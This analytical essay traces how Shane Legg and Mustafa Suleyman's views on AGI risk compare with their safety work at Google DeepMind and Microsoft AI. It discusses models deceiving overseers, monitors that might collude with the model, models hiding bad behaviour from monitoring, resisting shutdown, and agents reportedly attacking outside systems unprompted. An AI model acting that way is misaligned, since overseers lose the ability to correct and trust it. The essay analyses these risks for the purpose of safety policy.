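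That defence is weaker for Gemini than for a word processor. The contract names autonomous weapons as a possible use, so Google can't call that use unforeseeable. If Google altered a safety filter so that such a weapon could work, that would be support in the ordinary sense of the word. Nobody has shown that Google has done this, so the pledge may be intact, but the people at Google who signed it no longer have a reliable way to know.

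The promise was personal as well as corporate, so it still applied to Suleyman after he changed jobs. Legg is more directly affected, because he works for the unit that builds Gemini. Microsoft sells other companies' models alongside its own, so its agreement with the Pentagon may not involve anything Suleyman's division makes. If it does, Turner's question applies to Suleyman too.

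## How do Legg's early views compare with his work at Google DeepMind?

Legg still thinks AGI could be extremely dangerous, and he still prefers safety work on real systems to searching for a proof of safety. But he doesn't seem to have repeated his 2011 estimate of the chance of extinction, and he now works for a company competing in the kind of race he feared. He leads a council at Google DeepMind that recommends safety measures, while other people lead the company's model development.

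### What he is in charge of

Legg was DeepMind's chief scientist. According to a 2017 report cited in Wikipedia's article about him, he supervised recruitment, decided where the company should focus its efforts and led its AI safety work. By July 2023 he was chief AGI scientist.

*Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), a company post that Legg co-wrote, describes his main safety role, which is leading the AGI Safety Council. The council studies the risks of AGI and makes recommendations. A separate Responsibility and Safety Council, chaired by chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim and senior director Helen King, reviews research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles.

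It is less clear who runs the safety research itself. A speaker page for the TEDAI conference says Legg leads the technical AGI safety team, but the careers organisation 80,000 Hours describes Rohin Shah as the company's head of AGI alignment and safety. Perhaps Legg oversees the work and Shah manages it.

Neither man is in charge of Gemini. Nolan (2026) reports in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Koray Kavukcuoglu took over its development in August. Daily Sabah's *DeepMind to be led by Turk as Google shakes up AI division* quotes Pichai as saying that Kavukcuoglu is "responsible for all aspects of model development". Legg does not have the power to stop a release under any of these descriptions. He may have more influence than they suggest, since he is a co-founder and has worked with Kavukcuoglu for 13 years, but outsiders can't tell how often his advice is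 followed.

Some of Legg's newer duties concern what happens after AGI arrives. According to DonanımHaber's Turkish news report *Google DeepMind*, he advertised for a "Chief AGI Economist" who would report directly to him. The economist would study how AGI might affect scarcity and the distribution of wealth and power. In September 2026, Legg became a director and the managing editor of the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays about AGI. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, names Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google president, as the other directors.

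### Does he still expect a catastrophe?

In May 2023 Legg signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He had expressed a similar view in 2011, when he ranked AI as the century's greatest risk and an engineered pathogen as a close second. But the 2023 statement gives no probability, date or explanation of how extinction would happen, so people with very different estimates could sign it.

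Five months later Legg sounded fairly optimistic about the near future when he spoke to Patel. He expected "loads of great applications" and some misuse. He also thought people could give AGI a set of ethics that would make it behave much better than "the so-called doomers" feared. Patel didn't ask him for a probability of extinction, and Legg didn't give one.

Legg is also a co-author of Shah, Irpan and colleagues' *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a long paper about preventing severe harm. The paper counts risks that would "permanently destroy humanity" as clear examples of such harm, and leaves society to decide how serious a lesser event must be to count. Fortune (2025) noted that the paper didn't specify how AGI might lead to extinction.

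Legg may have stopped giving figures because he never thought anybody had a good one. As a senior Google executive, he also has obvious reasons not to tell reporters that his company's main goal has a 5% or 50% chance of killing everyone. Or he may now think the risk is lower. His public statements fit any of these explanations.

However, Legg has become more explicit about the role of governments. In 2011 he mentioned them mainly as possible participants in an arms race. In Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025), he called AGI "a very powerful technology" that "can and should be regulated".

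### The 2025 safety plan

The paper is 145 pages long and has 30 authors. It doesn't list Legg among the core contributors, so he may not have chosen its details. But one of its main choices closely matches his side of the argument with Yudkowsky in 2008. Shah and colleagues mostly choose rougher approaches to safety that are available sooner over approaches that they say could offer stronger theoretical guarantees but might not be ready in time.

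They sort the dangers into four areas, according to what kind of precaution would help:

- **Misuse:** a person deliberately gets an AI system to do harm, such as attacking critical infrastructure.
- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly does harm that its developer didn't intend. For instance, it might give its overseers convincing answers that it knows are wrong.
- **Mistakes:** the system does harm without realising it. An AI running a power grid might overload a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance.
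- **Structural risks:** harm comes from the way many people, organisations or AI systems interact, and correcting any one of them wouldn't have prevented it.

"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" concentrates on misuse and misalignment. According to the paper, ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual release, should deal with most mistakes. The paper leaves out structural risks because these often need new norms or institutions, which one developer can't create. The arms race Legg feared in 2011 is a structural risk, so the most detailed safety plan he has co-written doesn't cover one of his main early worries.

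To prevent misalignment, the paper proposes first training the model to have the right goals. This gets harder once the model is better at a task than the people judging it, so the paper suggests letting AI help with the judging. For instance, two copies of a model could point out flaws in each other's answers while a person decides which copy is right. This works only if the person can recognise a flaw that they couldn't have found alone. The developer would then use these judgements in training and search for unusual situations in which the model still behaves badly.

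Because training may fail, the paper also includes defences against a model that has the wrong goals. Developers would treat the model like an employee who might be a spy, giving it access only to what it needs. A monitoring system that uses little computing power would check the model's actions and pass suspicious ones to a more capable monitor. Before developers relied on these defences, a test team would make a model try to cause a harmless substitute for the real damage and see whether it succeeded.

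Two defences are much better than one if they fail independently. Suppose, for illustration, that training gives one model in ten harmful goals, and that monitoring misses one harmful action in 20. The chance that a given model has harmful goals and gets its first harmful action past the monitor is then one in 200. But the monitors are AI models too, and the same flaw in training could affect them. If a monitor always covered for a harmful model, the chance would rise to one in ten. The authors recognise this danger and say a good argument for a system's safety has to hold even if the monitors collude with the model.

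### Does the plan solve the "chicken and egg" problem?

Legg said in 2011 that researchers couldn't properly make AGI safe before they knew how it would work. The 2025 plan avoids this problem by assuming that AGI will be a more capable version of the models companies already build. Researchers can then test safety methods on those models, which they couldn't do in 2011. If AGI comes from a very different design, researchers will again face the problem Legg described.

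The authors also assume that AI won't stop at human level, and they find it plausible that powerful systems will exist by 2030. They therefore want "anytime" methods, which a company could start using quickly if it had to. They think AI might eventually speed up AI research, which would produce better AI and speed up the research again. Like Legg in 2011, they leave the speed of this process open, but they assume that capabilities won't jump far ahead of the computing power and research effort that go into them.

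That assumption still allows AI to improve very quickly. If automated researchers did a year's work in a month, a model might improve by a year's worth in that month without any sudden jump relative to the effort, and people would have only a month to find and fix new problems. The paper's solution is to let AI do more of the safety work, but people would then have to trust that AI before they had finished making AI safe.

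The plan covers systems up to the level of the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, which is well above Legg's minimal AGI. It leaves the new risks of superintelligence for later. But on the views Legg held in 2011, extinction could follow human-level AI within about a year, so there might be very little time to address those risks.

Shah defends this kind of planning in the 80,000 Hours interview. According to the extract in *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, he said his team usually looks between three months and five years ahead and isn't trying to solve the alignment of superintelligence "or else do nothing". The person who posted the transcript took this to mean the team would support a pause if it saw imminent danger. A pause would require the team to recognise the danger early enough and the company to listen.

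The paper recommends some investment in the slower, theoretical work that Yudkowsky favoured, including the use of formal mathematical methods. It also gives an example of theory settling a safety question in advance. Scientists on the Manhattan Project worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they had to rule it out by calculation because they couldn't risk finding out by experiment. Those scientists could start from well-understood physics, but the paper acknowledges that researchers are still far from understanding an AI model well enough to certify that all its outputs are safe.

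### Can a machine reason its way to good behaviour?

Legg's most personal contribution since 2011 is a proposal to make AI systems think explicitly about ethics before they act. He told Patel that trying to contain a very capable AGI was "probably not a winning strategy", so it had to have good values "from the get go". He borrowed the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). A language model's first answer comes from something like System 1. Developers can improve these answers with feedback, but Legg compared this to training yourself out of a bad habit and doubted it would be robust.

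In *System Two Safety*, a short talk that December, Legg (2023) counted an AGI as safe if it was at least as ethical as a competent, highly ethical person. He said any such system needs a good understanding of the world, reliable reasoning, and a clear specification of the values it should follow. A developer could then build a loop in which the system lists its options, predicts what each would lead to, judges the results by those values and picks the most ethical action. Legg called this "the obvious thing" and asked the audience to tell him why it was a terrible idea.

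Two months earlier, Patel had raised the most important objection, that a system can understand every ethical tradition and still care about something else. Legg had made nearly the same point in 2008. In 2023 he told Patel that developers would have to tell the system which principles to follow and keep checking that it followed them. When Patel asked how it would come to hold the right values, Legg replied, "Yeah, that's the challenge."

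Legg expected a system that already had good values to keep them, because undermining them would be inconsistent. That seems reasonable, but a consistent system with bad values would have the same reason to keep those. In the December talk he said specifying values wasn't "too hard" if people wanted fairly normal ones, because the model would already have learnt what normal human values look like. He may be right about describing the values to the model, but that doesn't show that the model would act on the description.

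Legg's proposal makes a system easier to check. If the system writes out its options and reasons, a person can see where it goes wrong before it acts. Legg thought this was safer than simply rewarding good behaviour, which might teach the system to deceive. Shah and colleagues similarly warn that if developers train a model to avoid setting off a monitor, it may learn to hide its bad behaviour.

Checking also depends on the written reasoning matching what the model does. Shah and Anca Dragan discuss this problem in one of the first essays on the DeepMind Institute's website, arguing that AI reasoning should stay readable so that people can look for scheming and deception. According to Cadena 3's *Google DeepMind inaugura un instituto para ampliar el debate*, an Argentine news report, they warn that newer designs are making the most powerful models harder to monitor. Their suggested remedies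 include limiting how many steps of calculation a model can do in sequence without leaving a readable trace, and requiring developers to show that a less transparent model is just as easy to monitor. Legg's method would need a rule of this kind, because people have to be able to read a model's ethical argument to check it.

### Waiting for a threshold

Legg's 2009 plan did not say how anyone would know when a team was close enough to AGI for safety work to concentrate on its design. By 2023 some companies were trying to define such points in advance. Patel asked whether a developer should have to meet particular safety standards at each level of capability or slow down. Legg called this sensible but "actually quite hard to do", and said DeepMind had been thinking about something similar.

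Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The company sets "critical capability levels", points at which a model could pose a much higher risk of severe harm without precautions. One such level might be the ability to give substantial help with a major cyberattack. For misuse, Shah and colleagues explain that the company tests a model on tasks that stand in for the dangerous ability and chooses a score that would count as a warning. It also forecasts when a model will reach the threshold, so that it can prepare in time.

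If a model reaches the threshold, the company is supposed to strengthen its security so that nobody can steal the model's weights, and restrict what users can do with the model. It might monitor how people use the model, allow only vetted customers, or train the model to refuse certain requests. Testers then try to get around the restrictions, and the company uses the results to argue that the remaining risk is low enough. By September 2025, the company had extended the Framework to models that might resist their operators' attempts to change them or shut them down. That month, TechBriefly's *DeepMind details AGI safety via Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) called the Framework a key part of DeepMind's approach.

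Like the 2009 plan, the Framework postpones the most demanding precautions until a system is close to being dangerous. It improves on the plan by specifying what to measure and by requiring some preparation before the threshold. It also treats abilities separately, so a model can trigger precautions long before it is an AGI. Because today's systems are much stronger at some tasks than others, this approach suits them better than waiting for one team to get close to AGI.

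The tests can still miss an ability if the testers don't find the right way to bring it out. A threshold also protects the public only if other developers have one too. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that if one company restricts a dangerous ability and another doesn't, a criminal can use the other company's model.

Legg now works at the same company as the team, which gives him much better access than the outside funder in his 2009 plan would have had. But his council makes recommendations, while the company decides whether its own precautions are good enough and also earns money from the model.

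### The race he feared

Legg had feared a race driven by secret panic, but the competition that followed has been mostly public. Google has strong reasons to hurry. When it reorganised DeepMind in August 2026, its next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months behind its June target. Nolan reports that two prominent researchers had left for competitors, Noam Shazeer for OpenAI and John Jumper for Anthropic, and that Alphabet's shares fell about 5% on news of the reorganisation.

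On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. Legg has known Amodei since about 2005 and told Patel they had talked about AGI safety on and off for years. In an interview published four days after Amodei's call, and summarised in CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*, Legg said AI capabilities mustn't outrun safety controls. He was sympathetic to the idea of slowing the release of frontier models without pausing it, calling it "interesting directionally" and "worth considering", but he didn't commit Google to anything.

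Google DeepMind's nearest thing to an answer is an essay by Hassabis, which the DeepMind Institute published on the day of Legg's interview. The essay had already appeared on X, so it wasn't written as a reply. It describes a watchdog like the one he had called for in July. According to Cadena 3, developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. If the tests proved useful, models could be required to pass them before release in the United States. The body would eventually write its own secret tests, so that companies couldn't prepare their models for them.

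A review like this might catch a dangerous model, but it wouldn't necessarily slow the race, because a company can train its next model while the body tests the current one. The coordinated slowdown that Hassabis allows for would deal with the race more directly. But somebody would have to decide when to call for it, and the companies furthest ahead would have the most to lose from it.

Shah and colleagues explain why Google might not want to slow down alone. They write that if a careless developer races ahead, "restraint from other developers may not accomplish very much". This is true, but every company in a race can say the same. Legg used a similar argument against Yudkowsky in 2008.

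In 2011 Legg feared that public awareness of AGI might set off a race, but he now edits a platform meant to widen public debate about it. The change makes sense, because once the race has begun, secrecy can no longer prevent it and public pressure might help restrain it.

### Did he help to create the problem?

Legg has arguably been unusually consistent. He took AGI seriously when doing so could hurt a researcher's career, and he has kept worrying about it while working for a company that profits from it. Fortune overstates his consistency when it says that 2028 has been his "median forecast" for decades, since he first gave that year a 50% chance in 2011. His views on safety have changed more than his forecast. He once doubted that AI could be proved safe, and has since described how a safe system might think. He has also gone from asking a small institute to back several teams to asking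 governments to regulate the technology.

Legg's consistency also strengthens one objection to his career, because he wrote about the danger before he co-founded DeepMind and can't say he didn't know about it. When Patel asked him in 2023 whether the company had done more for safety or for capabilities, Legg said he didn't know. He accepted that DeepMind had "accelerated capabilities", but thought much of the progress would have happened before long anyway, because other groups had large resources and researchers often find that someone else is about to publish the same idea. He pointed out that DeepMind didn't create ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures that helped attract investment to AI, though he admitted that the company's Go program, AlphaGo, had changed some people's minds.

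Legg said DeepMind had always had an AGI safety group and had helped make the subject respectable. In about 2013 its first safety hire, who had published on AGI safety before he joined, would only agree to work part-time because he feared that giving up his other research would damage his career.

This answer makes the uncertainty clear, but the test it applies to harms should also apply to benefits. If other people would soon have made DeepMind's advances in AI, others might soon have done its safety research too. Legg can reply that safety had far fewer researchers in 2013, so each one mattered more. But DeepMind's effect on the race went beyond its own research. Its rivalry with OpenAI, for instance, probably brought more money and talent into the field.

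Legg's December 2023 talk contains another possible defence, that there was "no separating capabilities from safety" because a system that understands the world badly will make dangerous mistakes. Some dangerous mistakes do come from poor understanding, but more capability also makes a system with bad goals more dangerous, as Legg recognised in his thesis. Progress on understanding and reasoning therefore helps only if somebody also solves the problem of values.

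The best case for Legg's choice is his early argument for making the first powerful AGI as safe as possible, which is easier to do from inside the team that builds it. But that team may not be Google's, and even if it is, Legg will need to persuade Pichai and Kavukcuoglu to take his council's advice when following it would delay a model they want to release.

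## How do Suleyman's early views compare with his leadership of Microsoft AI?

Suleyman has changed his mind about whether people can control AI, but much less about which problems deserve attention first. In 2015 he compared AI to washing machines and tractors. Ten years later he wrote that nobody he had met had a reassuring answer to how people would keep a superintelligence safe. In the same essay, he announced a team at Microsoft to build one. He wants Microsoft's superintelligence to be narrower than the kind he fears, and he has said that the company would abandon a system that risked escaping its makers' control. Microsoft's published policy contains a similar promise, but the company decides when the promise applies.

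### From DeepMind to Microsoft

Suleyman went on leave from DeepMind in August 2019, then moved to Google as a vice-president working on AI products and policy. In January 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind had hired an outside lawyer to investigate complaints that he bullied staff. Suleyman apologised and said he had accepted feedback that he drove people too hard.

Suleyman left Google in 2022 and founded Inflection AI with Karén Simonyan, who had also worked at DeepMind, and Reid Hoffman, who had attended the first meeting of DeepMind's ethics board. Inflection's main product was Pi, a chatbot designed as a supportive companion. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of Inflection's staff in a deal worth $650 million, according to Open Magazine's *Inside the Rise of Mustafa Suleyman, the Man Steering Microsoft’s AI Conscience*. Microsoft's chief executive,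 Satya Nadella, created a new organisation, Microsoft AI, to work on the Copilot assistant and other consumer products and research, according to TelecomTalk.

At first, Suleyman couldn't try to build AGI at Microsoft. *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that the company's contract with OpenAI barred it from pursuing AGI by itself and limited the size of the models it could train. In April 2025, Suleyman told CNBC that it was cheaper to stay a few months behind the leading models. Microsoft and OpenAI revised their contract that October, and Suleyman announced his superintelligence team on 6 November.

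### Containment in "The Coming Wave"

Suleyman wrote *The Coming Wave* (2023) with Michael Bhaskar while he was running Inflection. He defines containment as people's ability to control, limit and, if necessary, shut down a technology at any stage, from the laboratory to general use. Containment takes laws and treaties as well as engineering. He applies the idea to synthetic biology as well as AI, so if a terrorist used an obedient AI to design a virus, containment would have failed.

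He thinks containment may be impossible mainly because, historically, useful technologies have become cheaper and spread, and their inventors couldn't control what other people did with them. Governments have limited nuclear weapons better than most inventions, but nuclear weapons need rare materials and huge facilities, and nine countries have them anyway. AI is harder to contain because it improves quickly, can act with less and less supervision, and lets a small group do great damage. It also has so many uses that a ban would mean giving up a great deal. Countries, companies and researchers all compete to develop it, so none of them can easily stop alone.

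Suleyman still thinks containment is necessary because he considers the alternatives worse. Uncontrolled technology could lead to catastrophe, and a government determined to prevent that might put everyone under constant surveillance. Giving up new technology would leave societies without the means to deal with problems such as climate change. These dangers are strong reasons to attempt containment, but they don't show that it can succeed. Suleyman doesn't guarantee success, and he describes containment as a narrow path that societies would have to follow indefinitely.

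Suleyman lists ten measures. Researchers would do far more work on technical safety, and auditors would check advanced systems. Governments would gain time by controlling choke points, such as the supply of advanced chips. Critics of technology would help build it, and companies would adopt legal structures that combine profit with a public purpose. Governments would also regulate the technology, hire people who understand it and negotiate treaties. Laboratories would report their failures openly, as airlines do, and popular movements would press for change. The tenth measure is to make the other nine work together.

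Suleyman suggested that the law might require companies at the frontier to spend 20% or more of their research budgets on safety. That figure is specific enough to compare with his own group's spending at Microsoft, but the company doesn't seem to have published the group's share.

By 2023 Suleyman had clearly given up the confidence with which he had compared AI to a tractor, because he now thought it might be impossible to contain. But he still complained about distraction. In the book he calls the debate about when a superintelligence might arrive a red herring, and describes trying to discuss privacy or autonomous weapons in meetings but having to answer questions about consciousness instead. He was more interested in AI that could carry out long practical tasks, and he proposed testing whether it could turn $100,000 into $1 million. Legg later rejected a test of this kind.

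### AI that seems conscious

In *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming*, Suleyman (2025) turned to a danger he expected before superintelligence. He wrote that companies may soon build AI that shows every outward sign of being conscious. He worries most that people will believe the illusion so strongly that they campaign for AI rights and even citizenship (quoted by Willison). He wants developers to build AI that presents itself only as AI and doesn't claim to suffer or to want a life of its own.

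Suleyman dismissed this subject as "preposterous" in 2015, and he still has little patience with the philosophical question. In a newspaper version of the essay, *Seemingly conscious AI is coming* (2025), he called debates about whether AI can truly be conscious "a distraction", the word he once used about existential risk. But he now considers the illusion of consciousness urgent, because people can act on a mistaken belief long before anyone settles the question.

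Microsoft has turned his view into rules for his group's MAI models. The rules are part of its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, a 37-page document that Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026) dates to 14 September 2026. They forbid the models to claim feelings or rights. Microsoft also plans to test 15 kinds of behaviour, according to InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026), a Greek news report. In one scenario, a user seeks an emotional bond and the model must make clear that it is artificial.

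That may not prevent the illusion. When Suleyman presented Copilot in April 2025, he said it remembers "not just what you said, but who you are". A warm companion with a good memory could seem conscious to a lonely person even if it regularly denied being conscious.

Suleyman thinks the illusion also makes AI harder to control. *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports his claim that Anthropic's way of training Claude could make AI impossible to control. Anthropic says it is uncertain whether its models have any moral status. ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* quotes Microsoft's view that training a model to imitate consciousness makes it harder to contain and align.

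This is plausible, because a model that has learnt to talk like someone with interests of its own might also learn to defend them, and users who believed it might take its side. But Microsoft's rule would remove only one possible cause of resistance. A model that never mentions feelings could still avoid a shutdown if it had to keep running to finish its task.

Microsoft concedes in the same statement that the science of AI consciousness is "far from settled", which is hard to reconcile with the unqualified claim in its Code that MAI models "are not conscious". The rule doesn't need that claim, since a company can have good reasons to avoid imitation whether or not its models are conscious. A LessWrong user who shared Suleyman's next essay, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, feared that he would end up ruling out any ethical concern about how people treat digital minds.

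### A superintelligence with limits

Suleyman's essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) contains his clearest statement of the danger. He expects a superintelligence to keep improving by learning how to learn, so people would have to contain and align it "constantly, in perpetuity", and every laboratory, start-up and government would have to take part. He writes that no developer, safety researcher or policy expert he has met could explain how to guarantee its safety.

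Suleyman proposed instead to build "humanist superintelligence", which would consist mostly of systems that work on particular problems, such as medical diagnosis or clean energy, with real limits on their autonomy. He expected these to be easier to contain than a general system. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* that Microsoft would put human control ahead of maximum capability. Suleyman told him that accelerating at all costs "would just be a crazy suicide mission".

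The plan makes sense for some systems. A program that only reads scans and reports to a doctor has few ways to cause a disaster. But Suleyman's best example, Microsoft's diagnostic program MAI-DxO, is less narrow than it looks, because it works by coordinating general-purpose language models. It solved 85% of a set of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, against about 20% for human doctors, and got its best results with OpenAI's o3. So someone had to build and control a general model before Microsoft could have the specialised product.

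Another of his examples, an AI companion that helps everyone learn, work and cope with everyday life, spans more than one domain. If the most useful applications need a general model underneath, restricting each application doesn't remove the danger of the model. Suleyman also acknowledged that less safe forms of superintelligence might develop faster than the form he proposed. He thought companies and governments would have to coordinate to overcome this, and offered his essay as a start.

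In January 2026 Suleyman argued on X that containment has to come before alignment. NDTV Profit's *You Can’t Steer Something You Can’t Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO* reports that he defined containment as setting boundaries on an AI system, restricting its agency and enforcing the limits. Alignment meant getting the system to reflect human values, which he thought was little more than "asking nicely" without enforceable limits. This definition of containment is narrower than the one in his book. An AI that helped a terrorist while staying within its technical limits would be contained under the new definition but not the old one.

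The draft Code shows how hard it is to separate alignment from containment in practice. Its rules for human control, listed in Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), require MAI models to accept interruption, correction and shutdown, and forbid them to set their own goals, extend their access or hide what they have done from auditors. Most of these rules describe how a well-trained model should behave, so they are alignment under Suleyman's definitions. A limit counts as containment only if it holds when the model tries to break it. The Code includes some containment too. Microsoft intends to monitor the models, and it wants each one to use only the access its task requires, which an operator could enforce by withholding the rest.

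### Would Microsoft stop?

In December 2025 Suleyman told Bloomberg that Microsoft would stop developing any system that might escape human control. He presented this as company policy and pointed to Microsoft's 50-year record of caution, which had led most large American companies to trust it with their e-mail and operating systems.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) is the document that would put his promise into practice. Microsoft uses it to track five dangerous abilities in its most advanced models. One is "loss of control", the ability to prevent people from reliably directing, modifying or shutting down a deployed model. The previous version, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), set thresholds only for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy. Microsoft added loss of control about two months after Suleyman's interview, though that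 doesn't show he was responsible.

Microsoft first runs general tests of abilities such as reasoning, planning and software engineering. It runs them during and after a model's initial training, after later training and before release, then at least every six months. If a model does well enough, specialists test for the dangerous abilities directly and rate each risk as low, medium, high or critical. Microsoft must reduce any high or critical risk to medium or low before it releases the model. It promises to pause development and release if it can't reduce a risk enough, until better safeguards exist. It repeated this promise in its report for the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

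This is weaker than Suleyman's statement, because he said Microsoft wouldn't continue with a system that had the potential to run away, whereas the framework lets it continue if it judges the safeguards good enough. Several of the framework's example safeguards were also designed for a different problem. Training a model to refuse harmful requests can hinder a criminal, but it doesn't restrain a model that is evading its operators. Limiting the bandwidth between the model's weights and the outside world would help more, because it would slow down both a thief stealing the weights and a model trying to copy itself.

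Outside enforcement would make the promise more reliable. According to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lawmakers already use these documents as a reference. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, and the state can fine them if they don't. Microsoft could still change its framework, as long as it published its reasons.

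That law applies to developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and Suleyman's flagship, MAI-Thinking-1, may well fall short. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each active parameter and each token, which is a word or part of one. HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* puts the model at about 35 billion active parameters. The number of tokens needed to reach the threshold is therefore

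10^26 ÷ (6 × 35 × 10^9) ≈ 4.8 × 10^14

That is about 480 trillion tokens. The training sets that developers disclose have usually had a few tens of trillions at most. Later stages of training would add to the total, and Microsoft may have larger models that it hasn't released, so the law could still cover the company. The threshold for the strictest EU rules on general-purpose models is one-tenth as high, and MAI-Thinking-1 might reach it.

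The framework therefore supports one of Suleyman's positions much more than the others.

| Suleyman's position | How Microsoft would carry it out | Does the 2026 framework require it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI shouldn't seem conscious | The Code and its behaviour tests, in models trained from 2027 | No, unless the behaviour amounts to harmful manipulation on a large scale |
| Superintelligence should be specialised and have limited autonomy | Its choice of products, and the Code's limits on goals and access | No; Microsoft has to check advanced general models but may still build them |
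| Microsoft should stop if a system might run away | Repeated tests, then safeguards, then a pause | Yes, if Microsoft judges that it can't reduce the risk enough |

### What Suleyman runs now

Suleyman's job became narrower in March 2026, when Nadella put other executives in charge of Copilot. The Indian Express' *Microsoft shakes up Copilot teams, Mustafa Suleyman ‘freed up’ for superintelligence push* quotes him as saying the change would let him "focus all my energy on our Superintelligence efforts". He expected to spend the next few years building cost-efficient models for businesses. The same report suggests that Copilot's low usage was part of the background to the move. The Copilot app had about 6 million daily users that February, compared with 440 million for ChatGPT.

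The first large models from Suleyman's group, released in August 2025, fell short of the competition, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft restructures AI division to chase superintelligence*. The group announced seven more at Microsoft's Build conference in 2026. The main one was MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft's first reasoning model. Microsoft AI's *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) gives its release date as 2 June. It went into public preview on 12 August, and Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026) claims only that this "medium-sized" model is the best of its size. By mid-September the group also offered models for coding, images, speech and transcription, according to the page for Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026).

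None of these is close to the superintelligence that worries Suleyman, but the group has larger ambitions. In *Building a hill-climbing machine*, Microsoft AI expects computing power to grow a thousandfold in three years, or about tenfold a year, and says its job is to "push the frontier".

Suleyman's rules cover only part of the AI that Microsoft sells. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Copilot, now under Charles Lamanna, sends each task to a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft AI. The Code applies only to Microsoft AI's models. Microsoft is therefore selling access to Claude while Suleyman warns about how Anthropic trains it. The two positions are compatible if he is worried about Claude's successors rather than the current models.

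### Microsoft's answer to calls for a slowdown

Microsoft published the draft Code two days after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development, and after OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems without being told to. Microsoft said the attacks "prove that there's no time to waste". Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* reports that Nadella had voiced support for Amodei's idea the day before, and that Suleyman called the Code "a warning shot" and urged AI labs to start coordinating on safety.

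Microsoft said in the Code that it would accept less generality, autonomy or capability to keep people in control, but it did not commit to slowing down. It hasn't yet trained any model on the Code, and it plans to start using a revised version in 2027. In its request for public comments, it also asked how to "continue to accelerate progress" while keeping the necessary safety constraints. It doesn't seem to have announced a delay to any MAI model.

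Microsoft has accepted some outside testing of its AI models. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* describes agreements with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute. Specialists at the two bodies may find dangers that Microsoft has missed, but the agreements as described don't let them stop a release.

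### How much of the 2015 position is left?

In 2015, Suleyman described AI as a tool, which is how he thought it already worked. He still wants it to be one, and Microsoft's Code requires it to remain a tool under human control. But in 2026 Microsoft needs shutdown rules, auditors and tests to make AI work that way, and Suleyman has said that nobody knows how to guarantee control of the most advanced AI.

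He also still prefers to work on nearer problems, but he now counts superintelligence, a danger he once considered too remote, among them. In his August 2025 essay he called the alignment of superintelligence important, but wrote about what would happen before it arrived. By June 2026 he thought superintelligence itself was close, according to Llopart's *Microsoft AI asegura que la superinteligencia está cerca* (2026). That September, the headline of TechRadar's *Microsoft's AI chief fires shots at Anthropic* quoted him on a possible "catastrophic threat to human civilization".

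His views on jobs have changed in a similar way. In 2016 he thought AI was decades from replacing people on a large scale. Outlook Business' *Microsoft May Launch Its Own AI Model This Year* reports that in February 2026 he predicted AI would fully automate most office tasks within 12 to 18 months, which means by August 2027. In June he said AI would redefine work rather than eliminate it. Both could be true, but only if demand grew a great deal. If AI did 80% of the work in a profession, demand for that work would have to grow fivefold to keep everyone employed for the same hours.

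The third comparison is harder, because Suleyman doesn't seem to have said in 2015 what he would do if control were in doubt. He thought control was secure, so he had little reason to address the question. In 2023 he signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk, and that November he told reporters at the Bletchley Park summit that he didn't rule out a pause within about five years. His promise to stop a runaway system therefore builds on views he has expressed since his time at Inflection, and he hasn't yet had to act on it.

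### Did he change his mind or his job?

The more generous explanation is that Suleyman changed his mind as the technology improved. In 2015 the best-known learning programs played Atari games. By the time he wrote his book, language models could hold a conversation and write computer code, and in November 2025 he wrote that reasoning models had taken the field past "an inflection point". But the main argument for worrying, the danger of self-improving machines, was much older. Legg had set it out in his 2008 thesis, two years before he and Suleyman founded DeepMind. Better AI can explain why Suleyman came to think the danger was close, but not why he had been so sure that people would control it, which he doesn't seem to have explained himself.

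A less generous explanation is that he emphasized whatever suited his employer at the time. At Google he played down existential risk while the company was buying and defending AI research. At Microsoft he praised staying behind the frontier as a way to save money while a contract helped to keep him there, then announced a superintelligence team within weeks after the contract was revised. A promise of careful, limited AI also suits a company that sells to cautious businesses and whose own models trail the leaders. The LessWrong user who shared Suleyman's November essay expected some people to accuse Suleyman of "safety washing", or using talk of safety as publicity, but thought he was honestly trying to deal with the problem.

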